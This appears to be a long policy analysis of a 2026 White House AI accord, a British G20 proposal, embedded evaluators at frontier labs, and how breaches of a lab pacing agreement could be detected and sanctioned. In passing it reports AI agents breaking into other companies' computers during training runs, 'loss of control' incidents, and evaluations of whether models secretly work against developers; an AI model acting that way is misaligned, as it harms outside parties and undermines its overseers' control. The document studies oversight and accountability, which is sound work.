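Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, and Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to use the term where the law allows.

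The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that commentators discussed in October is the same document as the White House accord, so it adds no promises. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* gives the full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also uses both names for one agreement.

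xAI and Nvidia signed the accord although they do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon, which are Forum members, did not sign. Microsoft's absence matters more than Amazon's because Microsoft has a model close to the frontier.

### What the four layers require

The accord is a single page of 308 words, according to AI Central, a newsletter critical of it. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four layers of controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length.

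| Layer | What each company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which capabilities are too dangerous |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a project |
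| Outside auditor or evaluator | To work with one that independently assesses whether the controls work | Who the auditor is and what it may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Whether anyone else sees the reports |

If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a training run, as several did in 2026, the lab's controls should detect it, its internal team should fix the weakness, the auditor should check the repaired control, and the board committee should hear about it. None of these four layers requires the lab to tell the other company or the government.

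The auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a lab designs a monitor to read 1% of its agents' transcripts, an auditor could confirm that it does without asking whether 1% is enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They did promise to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

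AI Central objects that the accord uses "should" throughout, with no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, which is a little firmer than "should", but without a deadline nobody can show that a company is late.

### Whether it covers AI that builds AI

None of the four layers limits the use of AI to build AI or requires a person to direct the work. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking. It introduces the first three with "areas like", so a company could add automated AI R&D, as some safety frameworks do, or leave it out. A lab whose AI agents chose all its experiments and judged all the results would comply as long as the models behaved as intended and the four layers were in place.

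The accord could still help enforce promises that labs make elsewhere. For example, if Anthropic treated its 14-day wait as an internal control, the auditor would have to assess whether it worked, probably by examining records of which jobs used the new model. A rule that a person must approve every change to pretraining could work the same way. However, each lab chooses whether to treat such a rule as a control, so the accord gives labs no reason to adopt such a rule.

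### What the companies have done since

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the signatories have kept the accord, because its four layers do not require them to name their auditors or committee members or to publish any reports. By December 2026, a company could have carried out all or none of it without saying so. METR's November study of Anthropic, though similar to an outside assessment, began before the accord and measured how fast research was going, not whether the company's controls worked.

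It is also unclear how good the audits will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the loophole is real, because a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could close it by setting qualifications for auditors, but only if it were independent of the companies that founded it.

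### The British proposal

Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. In September 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the position to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He gave details to a committee of MPs on 30 November, the same day Amodei and OpenAI published their own proposals. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

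Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

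The announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

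This is still a proposal without an agreed text. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI, but the announcement lists no endorsements from any country or company.

enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays an analysis by Politico, reports that Burnham and his team were still working on the principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a great deal more work. An MP from Burnham's own party said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

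### What "control" means in it

The first guardrail describes oversight, in which AI follows people's wishes and people can notice a fault and intervene. A lab could meet this description without directing its research, for example by relying on a cut-off like OpenAI's.

Burnham described a tipping point at which AI improves itself "without human direction", and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. That phrase could mean that people must direct the research itself. The compact will need to specify whether they must, because a standard that only requires a working off switch would allow fully automated research, while one that requires a named person to approve each large training run would not.

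Even the weaker meaning could be demanding. If people must be able to tell when a system is going wrong, and there is no reliable evidence that today's methods will work on much more capable systems, developers could not yet show that such a system would meet the first guardrail. Read strictly, the guardrail would stop them from building one until the methods improved. Burnham has not said that he reads it this way.

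AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet near Miami in December 2026. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expects full standards to take years to develop. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the year before the summit would bring roughly two years of progress.

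### Obstacles in the G20

In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding US text that asks governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that leaders would be asked to adopt the principles formally at the December summit, which Trump is hosting. Britain's compact would be hard to describe as light-touch, because it would make every developer prove that people remain in control. Britain could still argue that the compact needs no new regulator, since AISI and similar bodies already exist.

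Independent checks also depend on access to the models. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (mitk.am, 2026) reports that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until US testers confirmed that the models did not threaten American systems. The US government can therefore delay the British institute's work on the models that matter most.

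Britain could instead work with a smaller group of countries. In September, Norway and Finland led a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, counts 20 countries and the European Union among the signatories, including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. It considers the statement only a call to action, though possibly the start of closer coordination. A compact among these countries would be easier to negotiate than one with the United States and China, but it would leave out the governments with authority over nearly all the leading labs.

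### Whether a light accord is a useful start

Supporters of the White House accord see it as a foundation. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it leaves questions unanswered. Some British officials have a similar sequence in mind for the compact, with standards that companies largely police themselves first and a formal global agreement later.

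Safety frameworks were voluntary before laws began to require them, which is some precedent for turning the accord into law. But a law that copied the accord would require audits and board committees without restricting automated research. Legislators would have to add any rule about human direction, and companies could cite the accord as evidence that such a rule was unnecessary.

AI Central's main criticism is that the accord is weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. This is true of Anthropic, which had called for a slower pace and embedded evaluators, and of OpenAI, which had called for mandatory national rules, but not of all six signatories. Zuckerberg had rejected an industry-wide slowdown, and Huang had urged governments not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". A text that all six would sign could hardly contain a limit on speed. Signing the accord did not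 stop Anthropic and OpenAI from proposing stricter rules in November.

AI Central also argues that the accord favours the companies that signed it. If a legislature turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for the same structure. For example, a start-up with only its founders and an investor on its board would need to recruit independent directors. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to keep competitors out.

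Smaller labs had also complained before the accord. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they were unhappy with the government's unpublished rules for frontier models. The accord's public one-page text is an improvement on those rules, and it imposes no costs on anyone who has not signed. The incumbents' advantage would come from a later law, which could exempt companies that do not train frontier models.

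The claim that every signatory already had all four layers is probably exaggerated. Hiring outsiders to test a model is different from letting them audit a company's controls, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found independent audits lacking even in some of the better frameworks. xAI, which the panel graded well below the leaders, may have to make real changes if it takes the accord seriously.

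### What a government's signature changes

Government sponsorship brought in companies that the labs had not recruited themselves. Only three labs were planning the standards body, and Meta opposed a joint slowdown. At the White House, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted the same text as those three labs on the same day, so no company had to commit first. The White House invitation probably mattered as much as the wording, since few chief executives would want to be the one who refused to sign.

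A sponsor can also punish companies without relying on the accord. In June, Trump set up a voluntary federal system by executive order for reviewing frontier models before release, and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model. A company that openly ignored a promise to the president would risk similar orders. Signing the accord does not give a company immunity. On 30 September, the day after the ceremony, the FTC disclosed an investigation into the disclosure and containment practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and it plans to compel executives to testify.

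But a government uses these powers for its own purposes. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. While he holds that view, a lab that quietly neglected its audits but stayed ahead of China might have little to fear from him. A later president could drop the accord or take it more seriously.

The accord also gives rival companies an official reason to meet regularly about safety standards, but the president's signature does not settle whether competition law permits the agreements they reach at those meetings.

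A G20 compact could cover companies that no US accord can, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, because China's government could make them follow whatever it had accepted in Manchester. If the compact included a precise rule on human direction, the companies that signed at Seoul would also have an international standard for their thresholds. With only four general guardrails, each company would interpret "control" for itself.

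## Detecting and punishing a breach

Even a precise definition of human direction will not deter labs from breaching an agreement unless breaches are detected and punished. Rivals cannot see from outside who directs a lab's research, so they depend on the lab's internal records and on witnesses who work there, and both can be misleading.

### Evidence that people still direct the research

Approval records show who approved an experiment and when, but a person can approve proposals without reading them. If one researcher approved 200 experiments in an eight-hour day, each got 2.4 minutes on average, which is too little time to judge a new training method. A lab could make its records look better by spreading the approvals over more people or having them refuse a few harmless proposals each week.

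An evaluator could test reviewers by slipping five faulty proposals into the queue. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of faults would miss all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), so missing them all would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the proposals. The test fails if an AI assistant spots the faults for the reviewer. In that case, the evaluator could ask the reviewer to explain, without AI help, why the last few approved experiments were worth running.

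Logs of agents and computing power show which model started each job, and when. They are good evidence of whether a lab kept to a waiting period, because an entry showing the new model doing research on its ninth day would nearly settle the matter. They are weaker evidence of who directs research, since a person may type in an instruction that an agent wrote, and an agent may work under a person's account. The lab also keeps the logs itself. Its suppliers' bills could expose computing power that the logs leave out. Anthropic, for example, relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But a bill doesn't show what a job was for, and the suppliers are not neutral. Google competes with Anthropic, and Google and Amazon each hold a stake in it worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic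 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Staff can explain what the records mean, but they see only their own part of the work and may misjudge even that. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone. That finding rests at least partly on what the company told METR, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report on uncutnews.ch. In interviews and informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, The Indian Express reported. METR thought the company's overall progress had only doubled. Both may be right, because single tasks can speed up far more than whole projects, but interviews alone would have given METR a very different picture.

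Staff will also have less to tell evaluators as automation advances. If agents ran a whole project, no employee could describe how the agents chose its questions. An evaluator therefore learns most by combining sources, for example by picking an approved experiment from the log and asking the approver about it the same week.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators have to do this checking from inside the lab. Amodei's September essay called for embedded evaluators to verify that a lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed terms with several organisations.

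Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

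OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The organisations have different levels of access, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* details the terms.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
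| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and interviews only with approved staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
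| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives assessors much less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. They cannot read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

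Apollo secured some protection. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing.

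thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the biggest gap for an agreement between labs. Even a perfect assessment of one training run would not show who chose the experiments behind it. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader and includes the company's practices, so it could extend to the 14-day waiting period.

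The evaluators also have too few people for the work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's busiest internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, so each of the six would have 5,000 to watch. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face attack had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. Evaluators who check for human direction could therefore end up approving summaries they have no time to verify.

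### Who pays them, and who sees what they find

METR accepts no fee from the labs it assesses, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. There is a similar question about Goodfire's independence, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

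An unpaid evaluator still depends on the lab for access, but this has not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In the original version of a review from May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress, and it invited METR to examine the claim. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR published its findings on 5 November, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. METR's public finding made the August position harder to defend, though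 the timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

Rival labs learn only what the evaluators publish. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models in early 2026, METR wrote each company a private report, and each could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published. The companies had no right to approve the joint public report. METR called this an improvement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but added that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

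METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced terms that would let METR tell one what it sees at the other. A lab can know whether its rival is complying without learning the rival's secrets. The evaluator could send every party a short statement on whether each lab kept the rule during the past month, broke it, or did not provide enough access to tell.

### Staff who report a breach

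Employees can notice what an evaluator misses, and a lab that plans to cheat has to trust everyone who knows. Employees who report a breach have only patchy legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. The act might not protect a researcher who reports that a new model helped design its successor on its ninth day, before the agreed waiting period had ended, because breaching a private agreement is not in itself a catastrophic danger. The researcher could still be protected if the lab had written the waiting period into the safety framework that the act requires.

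Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. These rules help only if the lab has misled investors.

An agreement could fill the gap by requiring each lab to release staff from confidentiality when they report to the evaluator, and to promise in their contracts not to retaliate. Staff might want this in writing because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. thezvi expects the dismissals to discourage others from talking, whether or not they were justified.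 Money may also discourage staff, since many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. At Anthropic, most existing holders cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so they could not avoid the loss by selling first.

### Expulsion, damages and deposits

If the evaluator finds a clear breach, expulsion would hardly hurt a lab that wants to race. It would hurt more if membership gave access to something a lab cannot easily replace, such as computing power. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to an expelled lab, though a joint refusal would raise serious questions under competition law.

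The other parties could also sue for breach of contract, if the law allowed the agreement. Each would have to prove what the breach cost it. OpenAI, for example, would have to show how many customers it would have won if it had not waited 60 days while Anthropic cheated. A contract can fix the damages in advance, but US courts refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the party in breach instead of estimating the loss.

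A deposit would work faster. Each lab would pay a sum into an account with a neutral bank, and an arbitrator would release it if the lab broke the agreement. A court might apply the same test to a forfeited deposit, but the lab would have to sue to recover it. The money should go to a third party, perhaps a fund for safety research, because rivals who could collect it would have a reason to make accusations.

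The deposit would have to be very large. With the invented payoffs used earlier, the smallest fine that deters a lab from cheating is about half the value the lab gets from a quarter of restraint. If cheating improves the lab's odds of winning the race, the fine must be more than twice that value. If a quarter of restraint were worth as much to Anthropic as its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the deposit would be about $9 billion in the first case and $37 billion in the second. Revenue is a crude stand-in for these payoffs. Anthropic could pay either sum, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Smaller labs could not, so the deposits would have to vary with revenue.

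### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a lab advertised that people direct all research on its models while agents directed most of it, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, but it would have to show that customers care who directs the research. If the lab announced that it was giving up its waiting period, nobody would be deceived, and the FTC would have no obvious case.

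An agreement can use this power without a new legal duty if each signatory makes the same precise public statement about its own conduct, for example "no new frontier model works on its successor for 60 days after training". A vague statement, such as Anthropic's that it would expect to slow down if others did, would be hard to prove false.

In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), an inquiry that can lead to civil penalties. The agency has since sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It also plans to ask METR for information, according to a CBS News report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC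 Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). If so, labs may hesitate to give evaluators material that could reach a regulator. In October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026), and it has announced no case since.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012. After reports in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data, the FTC took 16 months to announce a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. This was a record for a privacy case, but an AI lab could gain far more than that from a lasting lead.

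States can act as well. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public. California Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under California's frontier AI act, he can also seek up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter, for each time a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework.

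### Investors

Anthropic has been publicly accountable for what it tells investors since it listed its shares on 19 November. A company is liable for a materially false statement in its prospectus even if the mistake was innocent, but investors can recover only losses below the offer price, which was $83. The shares closed their first day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so the price would have to fall about 15% from there before anyone had such a claim. If it fell to $75, investors could recover at most $7.8 billion on the 980 million shares sold in the offering, less than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. For later statements, investors must also show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

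The law on misleading investors fits this kind of breach poorly. A lab that secretly let its newest model do research would probably improve its products, which would please shareholders until someone discovered the breach. Anthropic also told investors to expect automation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as presenting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. Investors could therefore hardly claim that a faster pace surprised them.

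The long list of risks protects Anthropic further. Anthropic warned that models could develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But US courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as a possibility when it has already happened. If Anthropic warned that it might lose oversight of its research after it had already done so, the warning could become evidence against it.

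Anthropic's other shareholders cannot impose restraint by vote alone, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. As Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh its public mission against profit. Under Delaware law, investors with shares worth at least $2 million can sue if the directors fail to do so, though courts usually defer to directors on such judgements. OpenAI may not list until 2027, so for now it would face far fewer shareholders over a comparable breach.

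### Staff, customers and the race to the top

A lab that breaks its word may lose the people it most needs. This is the reverse of Amodei's race to the top, in which good practice spreads from one lab to others. In November Amodei called these effects very strong and compared them to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to organise them. He also acknowledged that a leading company can influence the others more, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

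The record on embedded evaluators is a better test of the argument than his recollections of hiring. Competition for a good reputation led Altman to promise within a day to match Anthropic's commitment. But the agreements OpenAI signed 65 days later did not include the access he had promised, and its evaluators got much less access than METR received at Anthropic. OpenAI's terms fell short of its promise because recruits and journalists notice an announcement more readily than the terms of an access agreement.

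Customers would have even less information about a breach. The attack on Hugging Face was far more visible than a breach of a research rule would be, yet OpenAI reportedly told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers may have disliked the attack and still wanted the best model. A company that broke the agreement and gained the lead could attract customers, and some researchers, for the same reason.

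The threat of losing staff is more credible, because researchers can see some of what happens inside a lab and easily find other jobs. If ten people who understood a lab's pretraining left in protest, the lab might lose more time than it had gained by cheating. As AI takes over more of the research, the temptation to cheat grows, but departing researchers do less damage, so this threat weakens.

### Rivals ending their own restraint

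If one lab breaks the agreement, the others can resume research at full speed without a court or regulator, and they could do so within days if they had kept their staff and computers ready. But a false alarm could end an agreement that nobody had broken.

Monthly statements from evaluators could limit false alarms. If a statement was more than two weeks late, the other labs could suspend their own waiting period until it arrived. They could then respond to a lab that obstructed its evaluator without having to prove a breach. Penalties could also be proportional to the breach, so that the agreement could continue. For example, if one lab used a new model 20 days too early, the others could shorten their next wait by 20 days.

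However, proportionate retaliation leaves the cheating lab with its improved model. Forfeiting a deposit could add a penalty that remains after the other labs have caught up.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Chemical companies tried self-regulation with few sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the US chemical industry's association launched Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Members reported their own progress, and the association did not publicly expel those that fell short.

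In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other firms from 1987 to 1996. They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, and adjusted for how dangerous each chemical was and for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

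Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members, but that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. A likely reason is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies may follow a voluntary code well when compliance saves them money. A waiting period is more like pollution control, because the lab bears the delay but shares the safety benefit with everyone else.

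US nuclear operators created a stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees (1994) studied it in *Hostages of Each Other*, largely through interviews. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspected each plant for about two weeks, roughly every other year, and graded it. At a closed annual meeting, the chief executives learned how one another's plants had performed. The industry's mutual insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

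The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up INPO's peer pressure with its power to shut down plants. For years INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badly management had responded, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure alone had not been enough, but INPO's long record of complaints made it hard for the board to defend the managers once the regulator acted.

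The average US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. This decline is weaker evidence than King and Lenox's, because every US operator belonged to INPO, leaving no outside group for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

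| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Members report on themselves | Visiting inspectors | Evaluators whom each lab admits |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the association | Other chief executives | The lab, and the public after redactions |
| Cost of a bad result | Little | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Criticism |
| Regulator behind it | Pollution laws, but none that enforced the codes | Could close a plant | None with power to enforce a pacing agreement |

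Part of INPO's advantage came from the market. Power companies at the time mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so an operator that helped another improve did not lose customers to it. They also knew that one serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, which is why Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. Labs may share that concern after the attack on Hugging Face, but they compete directly for customers and cannot let a rival's engineers spend two weeks with their unreleased models. Independent evaluators could take the place of the visiting engineers, but labs still need something to replace the insurance premiums and the regulator.

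### Which sanctions come in time

When leads last only a few months, a sanction that takes a year may come after the defector has gained the lead it wanted. The delays below are rough estimates, counted from the day other labs learn of the breach.

| Sanction | What it requires | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals resume research | Prepared staff and computers | Days |
| Staff resign or speak out | Staff who know about the breach | Days to weeks |
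| Expulsion | A vote of the other members | Weeks |
| Forfeited deposit | An arbitrator's ruling | Weeks to a few months |
| Customers leave | A rival model that is as good | Months, if at all |
| FTC or state action | An investigation, then a settlement or trial | A year or more |
| Contract damages and investor suits | Proof of loss, then a settlement or trial | Years |

Finding a breach early limits the damage and speeds the response. If the newest model makes research about 26% faster than the previous one, as estimated from METR's findings, each week of forbidden work yields about a quarter of a week of extra progress. A lab caught after six weeks would have gained about a week and a half. A lab that cheated for a full year would have gained about three months, even before its gains compounded, which is as long as many labs' leads over their competitors. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic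 would be too slow, so evaluators would need standing access and a short list of facts to check each month.

Slow sanctions can still deter a lab that expects to be in business and subject to the same courts several years from now. They do little to deter a lab that expects AI to transform the economy before a case reaches trial. They may work better on individuals, because an executive who lies under oath to the FTC can face prosecution whether or not the lab wins the race. Because sanctions are slow, labs should put down deposits and agree on when rivals may resume research before they sign an agreement. Regulators and investors can then punish lies that come to light later.

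## How competition law treats such an agreement

Monthly statements from evaluators, deposits and agreed retaliation would make labs more likely to keep a pacing agreement. They would also make it easier to prove in court that the labs had agreed to slow down. US law forbids many such agreements between competitors, and European law has a similar ban. A lab's lawyers would have to ask whether the lab had made an agreement with its rivals, whether courts automatically condemn that type of agreement and, if not, whether it helps competition more than it harms it.

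### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Only an agreement between at least two parties can violate it, so a lab that slows down on its own does not. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period raises no problem under Section 1 as long as Anthropic decided on it alone.

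An agreement does not have to be written down or even spoken. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. The chain asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for films it had already shown. Most of the distributors went along. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation and took part.

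The Court has since become more wary of such inferences. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court threw out the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the consumers had alleged no facts suggesting an agreement.

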